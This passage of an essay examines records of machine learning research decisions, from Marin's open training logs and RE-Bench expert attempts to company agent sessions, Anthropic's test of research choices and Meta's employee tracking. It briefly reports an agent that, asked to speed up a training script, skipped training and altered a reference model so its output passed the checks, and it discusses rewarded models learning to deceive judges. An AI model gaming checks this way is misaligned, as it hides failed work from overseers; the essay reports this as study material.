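Hindsight still affects these accounts. In the report on the spikes, the author admits not knowing why the loss failed to recover. The later retrospective more confidently attributes the problem to the attention mechanism, although it also notes that the makers of Llama 3 seem to have trained larger models without QK-Norm. Other explanations are too brief to learn from. Several reports on the smaller model explain a restart from an earlier save only by saying that the author had "messed" up the run.

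Marin's records are weakest on the options the team had. The report on the spikes says that the team could have tried other things before QK-Norm but doesn't list them. Some discussion of these alternatives may survive in chat, since Open Athena lists a public archive of Marin's Discord server among its projects.

Marin's record also includes a kind of large-scale failure that is mostly missing from ResearchTrails, which covers only successful projects. The team discarded its first cooldown of the 32-billion-parameter model, which had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model. Answers to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had slipped into the training data. This lowered the score instead of raising it, apparently because the leaked answers used a different format from the test, so the model assigned lower probability to the test's own format. The team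 had also used a weak method of shuffling the data, which let similar examples bunch together. After the team fixed both problems and reran the cooldown, the GSM8K score rose from 55% to 69%.

### How much Marin has published

Issues linked in *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) suggest that Marin's GitHub numbering had passed 10,200 by October 29, 2026. GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one sequence, so Marin has far fewer experiments than that. An undated copy of Marin's code repository has 8,441 commits.

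Written reports are scarcer. Marin's page on Weights & Biases listed 59, dated from May 2024 to June 2025. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, an index the team edits by hand, gives one-line conclusions for at least 16 experiments. Four of those experiments found no major improvement or difference, and the conclusion for a fifth was that the method was not worth using.

It is uncertain how many runs Marin has done. An unlabeled counter in *Tootsie 8B rewarm v1 ("adept-phoenix")* reads 18,970, which probably counts all the project's runs, including restarts and brief tests. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) gives a firmer number. To choose the data for its latest model, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and released the runs as a dataset. The dataset covers poor mixtures as well as good ones, but all of its runs concern that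 one decision.

Marin's latest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token. It finished pretraining, the main stage of training, on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Marin's full-time staff had meanwhile grown from one to ten, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

### Other public traces

The best-known earlier record is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Engineers took turns watching the run and wrote down what broke and what they did about it. In the accompanying paper, Meta counted at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. When the loss diverged, the engineers usually lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier save. At one point they tried a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall and switched back. The logbook shows candidly how they kept a large run going, but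 much of it concerns faulty hardware, and the main research decisions came before it began.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight GPUs. Its public log has the code and measurements for every record since 2024, when the time to beat was 45 minutes. By mid-2025 it was under three minutes. Participants developed the Muon optimizer there, an example of how lessons from small models can matter for large ones. But the log lists only records, so a learner sees few of the ideas that failed to save time. Marin runs a similar contest.

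A newer contest limits the finished model to 16 megabytes and training to ten minutes. *Record candidate* (2026), one of its entries, names the earlier submissions it borrows from, so a reader can trace how ideas were combined, and reports an average over three runs. The contest also keeps a folder for runs that set no record. Submission numbers there had passed 2,100 by May 2026.

| Public trace | What it records | What it lacks | Size |
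|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B logbook | Engineers' notes on failures, restarts and changes during training | Most decisions made before the run | One run, over 100 pages |
| nanoGPT speedrun log | Code, measurements and a short description of each record | Most failed attempts | Dozens of records |
| Kaggle notebooks | Code with its results, often in several versions, from data science contests | Private work and most reasons | Hundreds of thousands of notebooks |
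| Public experiment trackers | Settings and measurements, including those of failed runs | Usually the goal and the reason for stopping | No public total |
| OpenReview discussions | Reviewers' criticisms, authors' replies and extra experiments | Nearly everything before submission | Tens of thousands of papers |

OpenReview, the website where several machine learning conferences handle their reviews, is the least obvious of these. ICLR, a leading conference, normally keeps rejected papers and their reviews public there. OpenReview records the reasons for research choices better than most of the others, because authors must defend their choices to critics and sometimes run new experiments within days to answer them. But authors are trying to get a paper accepted, so their stated reasons may not be the ones that guided the work.

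### How close Marin is to frontier research

Marin now works at a scale where many of its engineering problems resemble those of a large company. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the 535-billion-parameter model took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, at least 20 times as many as either of the two earlier runs that Dial describes. But Feuer puts Snowball, Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and those are behind the best private ones.

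Dial's account of the larger model is good material for teaching judgment. The team had 768 advanced GPUs from mid-July and wanted the best model it could train by December. Every week, it asked whether spending another week on making training faster would make up for the delay. Dial also ran the hardware heavily before launch and read many charts by hand to find problems that nobody had thought to test for.

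One of those problems involved the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. With one choice of optimizer, training looked fine at the planned learning rate, where the largest spike in the embedding's gradient was about 6 times the median. Raising the rate by 20% increased the largest spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased the spike to about 700 times. The planned rate worked but was close to failure, so the team changed the optimizer for the embedding. A model might learn from records like these to test settings near the one it intends to use, which it couldn't learn from the final settings alone.

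Some of Marin's judgment would transfer less well. The team kept close to designs it had already trained successfully, because a failed run would have meant losing the year's main project. A company looking for a new kind of model might reasonably take more risks. The record also reflects the habits of very few people. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a single researcher kept that run going for most of a summer, largely while working on other things.

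Marin's record also covers a narrower range of subjects than a leading company's. Most of it concerns pretraining, and the project's serious work on later stages began only in 2026. Feuer describes the public tools for reinforcement learning as immature and good public data as very scarce, while newer companies buy private datasets and build their own systems. Marin's record is therefore much more useful for learning how to keep a large pretraining run stable than for learning how to train a model to reason or act as an agent.

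No published work appears to have trained a model specifically to predict Marin's research decisions from its issues, runs and conclusions. Large models have probably been trained on parts of the record anyway. Microsoft (2026), for example, lists public GitHub code among the pretraining data for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. But code collected this way comes without the charts and reports that explain it, so the model can't easily connect a code change with its result.

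To build proper training examples, someone would have to link each issue to its code, runs and reports, then cut off the history before the decision to be predicted. Later edits make that cutoff hard to enforce. The first Spoonbill report still contains a promise of an update on a run in progress, though it was last edited on May 14, 2025, after the team had found the fix. That passage reflects what the researchers knew during the run, but authors may have rewritten other pages after learning the answer.

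A first attempt may not need much data, since Gong and colleagues improved a small model's predictions with only 375 examples. Testing would be harder, because the results of Marin's old experiments may already be in a model's training data. A fair test would need experiments that began after that data was collected, with the model's predictions saved before the results came in.

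## Attempts to record researchers at work

Marin's public record is weakest on the options that researchers considered and passed over, because people mostly weigh those in conversation or in their heads. Recording researchers as they work could capture more of these options. In *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from around the start of 2023, a Google engineer argued that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, should record their daily work so that later models could learn to do it. The engineer knew of nobody in any science who was already collecting data on their own work for this purpose.

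### What the proposal would record

The easiest data to collect is material that researchers already produce. Many of them write in Google Docs, which keeps earlier versions of each document. A model could learn to predict the writer's next insertion or deletion from a half-finished draft, which is behavior cloning with edits as the actions. The dataset could include years of existing documents from the start.

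| Source | What it would add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Document histories, messages and email | Drafts, deletions and responses to criticism | Very little, once someone backs up the histories |
| Screen and keystroke recordings | Nearly everything done on a computer, including web searches and unsaved code | Intrusive and possibly distracting |
| Recordings of meetings | Questions, objections and ideas that nobody writes down | Everyone present has to agree |
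| Spoken commentary | The reason for a step, given while taking it | 10–20% more working time |

The author expected code to matter less than written discussion, where most of the important ideas appear. The gaps in ResearchTrails support that view.

OpenAI had already used screen recordings from YouTube to train a model to play the video game Minecraft. The recordings didn't show which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their keystrokes, trained a model to infer keystrokes from video, and used that model to label about 70,000 hours of other people's play. No comparable collection of research videos exists, so researchers would have to start recording long before anyone could use the recordings.

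The commentary estimate comes from Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher who had filmed a session of work on the small problem of whether a transformer could infer word order without the usual information about it. Nanda estimated that narrating normal work would add 10–20% to the time it takes. That is four to eight hours over a 40-hour week, and the essay suggests that most researchers do it only occasionally, if at all. The figure is one person's guess, and it leaves out any effect of talking on the quality of the thinking.

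### The case for imitation over reward

The author preferred imitation mainly because it seemed safer. A model rewarded for research that human judges approve of may learn to win approval by deceiving them. A model that only predicts what a researcher would do next seems less likely to try anything so unusual. If imitation fell short, the author would add human feedback only at the end, on the intuition that less feedback gives a model less opportunity to learn to game the judges.

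An imitator would probably level off at or below human ability, but the author thought it would still be worth having because many copies could work at once and each could work faster than a person.

This argument depends on how well the researchers behave. Those in McGreivy and Hakim's review often chose weak baselines, and an AI trained to imitate them would learn to do the same, although reviewers would at least already know how to look for this kind of cheating.

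The author also hoped the data would speed up alignment research more than work that makes AI more powerful. That seems less likely, because much alignment research consists of training and testing models, and the author concedes that its code may look much like other AI code. A model that learned from alignment researchers how to choose good experiments could probably choose them for other AI research too.

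### Privacy, security and consent

A full recording of someone's work contains much that isn't research. Screens show private messages and passwords, and meetings include people who never volunteered to be recorded. The essay's author therefore wanted researchers to ask everyone in a meeting for permission and to explain very clearly what the recording was for.

A central archive would also make it easier for a hacker or an insider to do a lot of damage, and some alignment research could help people build more capable systems. A model trained on the archive could leak its contents. The author imagined users prompting a public model for a company's secret research, or testing arguments on a simulation of a well-known researcher to find out which was most persuasive. These risks are smaller if only a few trusted people can use the model.

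The author proposed safeguards under which participation would be voluntary, storage would follow clear rules, as few people as possible would have access, and each researcher would decide when to release their data and to whom. Researchers might store the recordings themselves. The author also warned against a culture that expects everyone to take part, partly because a field known for constant surveillance would put off newcomers.

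Control over release is probably the most useful of these, since consent is hard to take back later. A researcher can ask an archive to delete a file, but a model that has already trained on it will usually keep some of what it learned. Volunteers also can't know how capable the eventual model will be, or whether it will compete with them for work. (Employers who record their own staff face a harder version of the problem, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.)

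### Who has tried it

By 2025 some AI researchers were doing roughly what the essay proposed. The Information reported that they were recording their work in the hope that models would learn to do their jobs and speed up their research. They compared this to training a new colleague who could read or hear every meeting the organization had held and see every decision its staff had made on a computer. No public dataset of such recordings appears to exist, so outsiders cannot check whether models learn anything from them.

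Alasdair Russell's genome-editing group at Cambridge has gone further in organizing what it records. Russell described the system at a 2026 conference, and Air Street Press reported on it. The group logs spoken and written exchanges and turns each idea into a point on a graph. A point branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, branches merge when separate evidence leads to the same conclusion, and a point goes dark when people quietly stop working on it. One AI agent scores the ideas for novelty, and another tries to learn how the scientists think. The graph preserves the options that code histories lose, but there are no published results yet on whether the second agent is learning anything useful.

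*AI Researcher Hub* recounts Shiro Takagi's failed attempt to log a person's research by hand, then describes a platform of the same name that logs AI agents instead. The software automatically captures an agent's commands, file changes and commits. Each choice between options gets its own entry with the reason, and other agents can comment directly on that entry.

The platform also handles privacy more simply than a recording of a person could. It shows the public a summary of each command, masks anything that looks like a password, and does not publish a project while a possible password remains unmasked. A human has to press the button that makes a project public, and the platform deletes projects that stay private and inactive for a day. But it records the judgment of today's agents, which may not be worth copying.

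Researchers who work through coding agents now leave a partial record of their work in the transcripts. The blog Data Leverage describes these transcripts as a log of the user's decisions and thinking that takes no extra effort, and calls this much more pleasant than the idea of working on a live stream. The transcripts miss whatever the researcher decided before typing the first instruction, which may include the choice of project.

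### Timed attempts by experts

Researchers have also recorded experts to compare them with AI. The best-known case is RE-Bench, released in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In it, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine learning tasks, for a total of about 570 hours. METR published the tasks, the data from the experts' attempts, its analysis code and the AI agents' runs.

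METR's Neev Parikh described the setup in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. METR drew the experts from its professional contacts, leading PhD programs and its job applicants, and gave each a task that suited their experience. Each task starts from a working solution that scores 0. A score of 1 means doing as well as the task's designer, who had spent days or about a week on it.

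In one task, the expert receives a damaged language model and a smaller, intact one, and has to get the damaged model's loss as low as possible. The rows of the damaged model's embedding table are in the wrong order, but the expert knows only that something is wrong with the table. An expert who works out what happened can put the rows back, while one who doesn't may spend the day retraining the model. The task therefore requires some research judgment, because the expert has to decide how long to look for the cause before trying to fix the symptoms.

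RE-Bench has about ten attempts at each task, all from the same starting point, which code histories almost never offer. ResearchTrails has one path through each project, so a learner can't see what a different team would have done or how well it would have worked.

The experts usually made little progress in the first two hours, which they spent reading and getting to know the problem. The agents of the time wrote and tested code within minutes but then often got stuck repeating the same approach. An expert's first two hours may be the most valuable part of the attempt for a learner, but a list of scores over time contains almost no information about them.

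One agent also took the kind of shortcut that the forum essay's author had feared from models that pursue a score. Asked to make a training script faster without changing the result, it skipped the training and altered a copy of the reference model so that the output would pass the checks.

Later comparisons were smaller. For *PaperBench* (2025), eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning tried to replicate published papers, making three attempts at each of four papers. They kept timesheets, which included hours when their experiments ran unattended. OpenAI's o1 model led at first, but the people overtook it after 24 hours. As in RE-Bench, the participants worked on questions that others had chosen.

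A more recent comparison raises doubts about how much human records would add. Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents worked on the same benchmarks, and their best methods beat the human ones. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas didn't improve their results. Eight hours is a short time, though, and the agents could use benchmark scores to see what worked. On problems like these, records of expert judgment may add little. They would matter more where there is no benchmark score, but none of these three studies covers that case.

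### Learning from failed chemical reactions

The clearest evidence that records of failure can be useful comes from chemistry. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, a 2016 paper in *Nature*, Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College trained a model on old notebooks from Alexander Norquist's lab, which makes crystals that combine metal oxides with organic molecules. Norquist explains in a Haverford College article that a paper on five new compounds would describe five reactions, though the lab might have run a hundred.

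According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team collected nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work and described each by almost 300 properties. They then trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for a boundary between classes, such as successful and failed reactions, and so needs examples of both.

The team tested the model's suggestions in the lab on new combinations of ingredients. The suggested conditions produced crystals 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions the researchers chose. ChemistryViews reports that the model did just as well when the new organic ingredients were less similar to the old ones, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of known recipes. The team also turned the model into a flowchart that people could read and drew three new chemical hypotheses from it.

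This success, however, came from learning from outcomes rather than from imitation. Every reaction in the notebooks had a result that the chemists could judge by the same standard, and the model learned which conditions work, not how Norquist would choose experiments.

A later study from the same group suggests that copying the chemists' choices would have been a mistake. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, looked at 557 reactions that three students ran over three years. Almost all were at pH 8, the value in the published work that the students started from. When the team ran reactions under random conditions, crystals formed over a wide range of pH. Popular ingredients were no better than unpopular ones. At least one of ten random reactions succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular ingredients and for 21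 of the 28 unpopular ones.

The team then trained one model on 467 of the human-chosen reactions and another on 370 random ones, and tested both on 110 new reactions.

| Training data | Reactions | Correct predictions | Successful reactions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 467 | 69% | 46% |
| Random | 370 | 79% | 85% |

The test reactions were random too, which gave the model trained on random reactions an advantage. But the team also ran 100 reactions that one model predicted would work and the other did not. For two ingredients, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on human choices did better, with 16 successes in 20 reactions against 12 in 20. For six other ingredients, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each ingredient.

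The students' notebooks included their failures, so the missing information was about conditions nobody had tried. A model that imitated the students would have proposed pH 8 nearly every time. Machine learning researchers have similar habits, and recording their work more thoroughly would not by itself reveal which habits are bad.

### What a useful record contains

Two proposals from 2026 specify what to record. Magas's *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks* proposes a public dataset with one record for each attempt at an experiment. Each record would give the goal, the hypothesis if there was one, the text of the run, what the scientist observed, whether the run succeeded, how it departed from the plan and what the scientist did about it. For any item inferred from the notebook, the record would point to the supporting passage.

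That would be good material for teaching a model to troubleshoot, and it would have preserved the nine diverged runs of the linked-router project along with their cause. But a record of an attempt begins only after the researcher has chosen what to attempt. Air Street Press proposes recording each decision in six fields. The table shows these fields filled in for week 6 of the linked-router project, with invented figures for confidence and cost.

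| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence available at the time | With both routers tuned, the new one leads by 0.3% overall and by 2% on code. |
| Options considered | Stop, test a larger model, or develop the router for code |
| Expected result, confidence and cost of each | Stopping frees six weeks. A larger model has a 15% chance of restoring the lead and would use most of the budget. Working on code has a 40% chance of a solid 2% gain and takes four weeks. |
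| Choice and reason | Code, because it is the cheapest way to find out whether any of the lead is real |
| What happened next | Two variants failed and one worked. |
| How this changed the researchers' view | They are now fairly confident that the router helps with code, and still doubt that it helps elsewhere. |

The researchers would write the first four entries in week 6 and the last two in week 10. Air Street Press also wants the record to preserve disagreements. One of the two researchers wanted to quit in week 6, and a single agreed reason would hide how close the decision was. Even a complete record has results only for the option they chose, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

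### Why the entries must come before the outcome

By week 10, the researchers know that the router works on code. If they fill in the whole table then, they may remember having been 80% confident. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$(p - y)^2$$

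Lower scores are better. The honest forecast of 40% scores $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$, and the remembered forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. The rewritten record makes the researchers look like much better forecasters than they were, and a model that learned from it would be too confident about weak early results.

The same problem affects the choice itself. If someone writes the history $h_t$ after seeing the outcome $o_t$, a model trained by behavior cloning really learns

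$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

and when it later has to choose an experiment, it doesn't have $o_t$. It may have learned to rely on hints that exist only in hindsight, such as a passing remark in the week 6 notes that code "looked promising".

Registered Reports solve part of this problem, because reviewers approve the plan before the data exist. But as Air Street Press points out, they commit researchers to a single plan, while a record of research also needs to show how and why the plan changed.

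Software can make later changes visible. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that keeps a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions, each with an optional confidence level. Observations link to the hypotheses they support or refute, and nothing in the history is ever erased. The notebook is also "hash-chained". In a typical hash chain, each entry $e_k$ gets a short code

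$$c_k = H(e_k, c_{k-1})$$

where $H$ is a function whose output changes completely if its input changes at all. Because each code depends on the one before, anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute all the later codes. That protects the record only if someone else has a copy of the codes, since a researcher could otherwise write the entire notebook the night before sharing it.

### When logging becomes performance

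An entry with a correct timestamp can still be dishonest. Air Street Press warns that people start to write for the score once somebody scores the decisions in a log, and that electronic notebooks already contain a lot of tidying done after the fact. The invented researchers chose the linked router in week 1 because it took a day to code. If they expected a manager or a funder to read the log, they might give a more respectable reason and list two alternatives they never seriously considered. A model trained on many such entries would learn to give the kinds of justification scientists like to see, which is roughly what it can already learn from papers.

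Short entries help because they leave less room for performance and people are more likely to keep writing them. Air Street Press would much rather have ten minutes of honest reflection per decision than an hour of performance. At the ResearchTrails average of 22 decisions per project, that is less than four hours of writing instead of more than half a working week. The actual time would be longer, since ResearchTrails counts only decisions that reached the code.

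## The private records of AI companies

AI companies already hold detailed records of their research, because the shared code repositories, chat channels and coding agents their staff use automatically save much of the work done in them. Outsiders know about these records only from what the companies publish and what employees leak.

Google described an early use of such material in 2023. Its DIDACT project trained a model on the process of writing software instead of only on the finished code. Google's engineers share one very large repository and a common set of tools, which log their edits, failed builds, repairs and responses to code reviewers. Each training example combined the state of the code $s_t$, an intent $i_t$, such as a reviewer's comment, and the action $a_t$ that the engineer took next. The model learned

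$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, i_t)$$

which is behavior cloning with the purpose of the action supplied. If an engineer added a parameter to a function and then moved to the function's description, the model could use the first edit to work out what the second should be. Google built internal tools on the model to resolve reviewers' comments and repair failed builds.

DIDACT required no extra writing from engineers, which made it practical across a whole company. But it covered software engineering, where a reviewer or an automated check quickly determines whether a change is acceptable. An intent such as "fix this error" also explains much less than a researcher's reason for choosing one experiment over another.

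### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explain at length how AI is changing the companies' own research. Neither company says there whether it trains models on its researchers' records. Both describe analyzing those records, so they must keep at least some of them in searchable form.

| Record | What the companies have disclosed | What outsiders can only infer |
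|---|---|---|
| Code | Anthropic can estimate how much of its merged code Claude wrote (over 80% in May 2026) and can compare old changes with later failures. | The history includes experimental code that researchers abandoned. |
| Training runs | OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per researcher since January 2025. | The company keeps full logs of failed runs and can connect each run to the question behind it. |
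| Chat | OpenAI counts the daily posts in a channel where researchers ask for technical help. | Other channels contain arguments about which ideas to pursue. |
| Agent sessions | Both companies use AI models to judge whether sessions succeeded. | The companies keep complete sessions for years. |

A large lab would have little reason to delete the logs of its failed runs, since its researchers need them to avoid repeating mistakes. It is less certain that companies keep every agent session, though they have a safety reason to do so because they must watch for agents that misbehave. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a security incident in July 2026.

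Private code histories can also include the consequences of changes, which public ones lack. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. To do this, the company had to trace each failure to the change that caused it. ResearchTrails does not link decisions to their results in this way.

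Agent sessions can be even more informative. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The record of such a session contains the whole diagnosis in order, including the settings that were ruled out. However, Claude makes most of the decisions in it, and someone hoping to learn from human researchers would find only the engineer's opening request.

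These sessions are also mostly recent. Among OpenAI's research staff, median use of its coding agent was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Any remaining records of the decisions behind older models are in code, run logs and chat.

### How agent-based work leaves records

OpenAI's figures give a sense of how quickly records made by agents are growing. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time.

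EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes newer figures that OpenAI published in November. The table shows the value of agent use per researcher per day. The September row is calculated from the growth rates OpenAI gave for October.

| Month in 2026 | Median researcher | Researcher at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| August (middle of the month) | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
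| September | About $1,500 | About $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These amounts use the prices that OpenAI charges customers, so they differ from its real costs by an unknown amount. They also only roughly indicate the volume of records because, as OpenAI warned, spending can rise when researchers switch to more expensive models or the agents behave differently. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

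OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish a task without human help. It grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them.

| Task | Period in 2026 | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
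| Watching training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Anthropic has reported a higher figure, 76% in May 2026 on its most open-ended tasks, up 50 points in six months. The two companies sort and judge their tasks differently, so their rates aren't comparable.

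Failures and interruptions may be more useful than successes for teaching research judgment. Suppose the two researchers with the linked router had asked an agent to find out why nine runs diverged. The agent starts rewriting the router, and one of the researchers stops it and tells it to check the learning rate first. The session then contains the problem, the step the agent was about to take and the researcher's correction, all recorded before anyone knew why the runs diverged. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. Each task will contain fewer of these corrections as agents manage more tasks alone, though the number of tasks is growing fast.

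Researchers are also typing to agents about problems they once described aloud to colleagues, so conversations that used to leave no record now leave one. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

The decisions that matter most are still largely missing from the sessions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from the research group Epoch AI, which begins with deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In the linked-router project, the agent sessions would have covered the nine diverged runs thoroughly but could easily have missed the week 6 argument over whether to quit.

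### Anthropic's test of research decisions

Anthropic has used its private records to test whether models can choose a better next step than its own researchers. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a point where the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. It found 129 of these detours.

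Various Claude models then saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

This kind of test is possible because the record continues past the decision. Gong and colleagues could reward a model only for matching the researchers, while Anthropic could look ahead in the session, find the mistakes and credit a model for avoiding them. Air Street Press attributes this to researchers working in a tool that logs by default, which keeps the reasoning, detours and outcome in one place. Biologists, by contrast, do much of their reasoning in hallways and at the bench, and the result arrives weeks later somewhere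 else.

All 129 cases were moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. As a check on the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

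The choice of cases could produce numbers like these even if the model and the researcher were equally good. Suppose a method has three equally promising variants, and only one will work. The researcher and the model each pick one at random. A judge who knows which variant works compares the picks and settles ties by tossing a coin.

| Model's pick compared with the researcher's | Cases where the researcher picked a failure | Cases where the researcher picked the winner |
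|---|---|---|
| Better | 1/3 | 0 |
| Equally good | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worse | 0 | 2/3 |
| How often the judge prefers the model | 67% | 17% |

The example matches Anthropic's 64% and 20% partly by coincidence, since real options are rarely equally promising and Mythos Preview wasn't guessing. But it shows why we can't tell from either number who has the better judgment. Sorting decisions by outcome puts the researchers' bad luck in one group and their good luck in the other.

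To compare the model with the researchers overall, one would need to know how often the researchers go wrong. If they choose poorly at a fraction $q$ of decision points and well at the rest, the judge would prefer the model's step at a rate of about

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

If researchers choose poorly 10% of the time, the model wins about 24% of all comparisons, and it wins half only if they choose poorly about 68% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't report $q$ and the 20% is a rough figure for several models together. Still, a company that let Mythos Preview overrule its researchers at every step would probably have made worse choices overall, unless those researchers were wrong most of the time.

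The judge may also have been biased, because Claude was grading Claude and models may favor answers that resemble their own. The 127 strong moments rule out a judge that almost always prefers Claude, but a milder bias could have raised both figures. Anthropic reports no comparison with human judges.

The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led but had to imagine where the model's would have led. This is the selective labels problem, and it biases the judgment against whoever made the known mistake. Air Street Press suggests that laboratories sometimes pay to run the option they didn't choose, which could take weeks in biology. In a coding session, a company could often restore the files from before the detour and have an agent carry out the model's suggestion, at least when the experiment is cheap. Anthropic doesn't report having done this.

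The improvement from 51% to 64% is more convincing than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same 129 cases and the selection favored them equally. It amounts to about 17 more wins, and with so few cases, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any material from these sessions was in Mythos Preview's training data. Opus 4.5 came out before the sessions, so it couldn't have had that advantage.

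### Recording office work at Meta

Meta tried to collect records of work much more broadly. Roytburg (2026) reported that in April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered a set list of work applications and websites. According to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), Meta's AI division told employees in a memo that they could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work".

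Many employees objected. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* complained that leaders had announced the program to a limited group and had not produced a completed privacy review when employees asked for one. In May, flyers appeared in meeting rooms, bathrooms and on vending machines at several US offices. The Next Web (2026) reported that they called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited the law that protects workers' right to organize. Meta had also recently laid off nearly 8,000 people, which probably made staff less willing to train software to do office work.

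By early June, the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). A half-hour pause is enough to check a bank balance, but employees have to remember to hide anything private.

Later that month, Meta discovered that anyone in the company could access some of the data. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reports that employees' full prompts to AI systems, transcriptions, performance data and private conversations were exposed. Meta's technology chief had promised that the data would be "tightly controlled". The company said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed anything, and paused the program while it investigated. In September, Business Standard's *Meta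 tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended.

Meta's program started without the safeguards, such as voluntary participation, that the forum essay on recording alignment researchers had proposed. Its staff became angry, and the dataset was suspended.

Even if Meta's recording of its staff had run smoothly, little of the data would have concerned machine learning research. Meta wanted examples of how people complete everyday computer tasks, such as navigating menus, and it recorded staff in every kind of job. These presumably included some AI researchers. But clicks and keystrokes would show that a researcher had opened a chart and cancelled a run, not why. The prompts to AI systems, which Meta could collect without recording mouse activity, were probably the most useful part for learning research judgment, because people explain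 what they want when they write to an agent.

### Buying the archives of failed startups

Companies can also buy records of work from businesses that no longer need them. Forbes reported in 2026 that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, arranges sales of their old Slack messages, emails and Jira tickets (records of assigned tasks and software faults). AI developers use such archives to train models on office work. A typical archive sells for $10,000 to $100,000, though cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, received hundreds of thousands of dollars for its own.

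These prices are low by the standards of AI research. The cheapest archives cost less than half as much as the agent time that a heavy user at OpenAI used on an average day in October. Unlike commit histories, the archives contain dated messages in which colleagues disagree before they know who is right. Most of the people who wrote these messages had no idea that anyone would sell them, so the archives contain little of the performance that spoils a log written for an audience. The trade is also hard to defend on privacy grounds, because most of the writers did not expect it.

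Most startups that close never did any machine learning research, however. Their archives can teach a model how a small company handles a late delivery or an unhappy customer, and perhaps how its managers decide to drop a product. The archive of a failed AI lab would be far more relevant because it could include complete records of unsuccessful research projects, which ResearchTrails lacks. But the lab's most valuable records might go to whichever company hires its researchers or buys its technology, and would then stay private.

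## What can be learned by copying logged decisions

If a company trained a model by behavior cloning on all its logged research decisions, the model would make roughly the same choices as the company's researchers. Its usefulness would depend on how good those choices were and how closely the model kept matching them over a long project.

### How small errors add up

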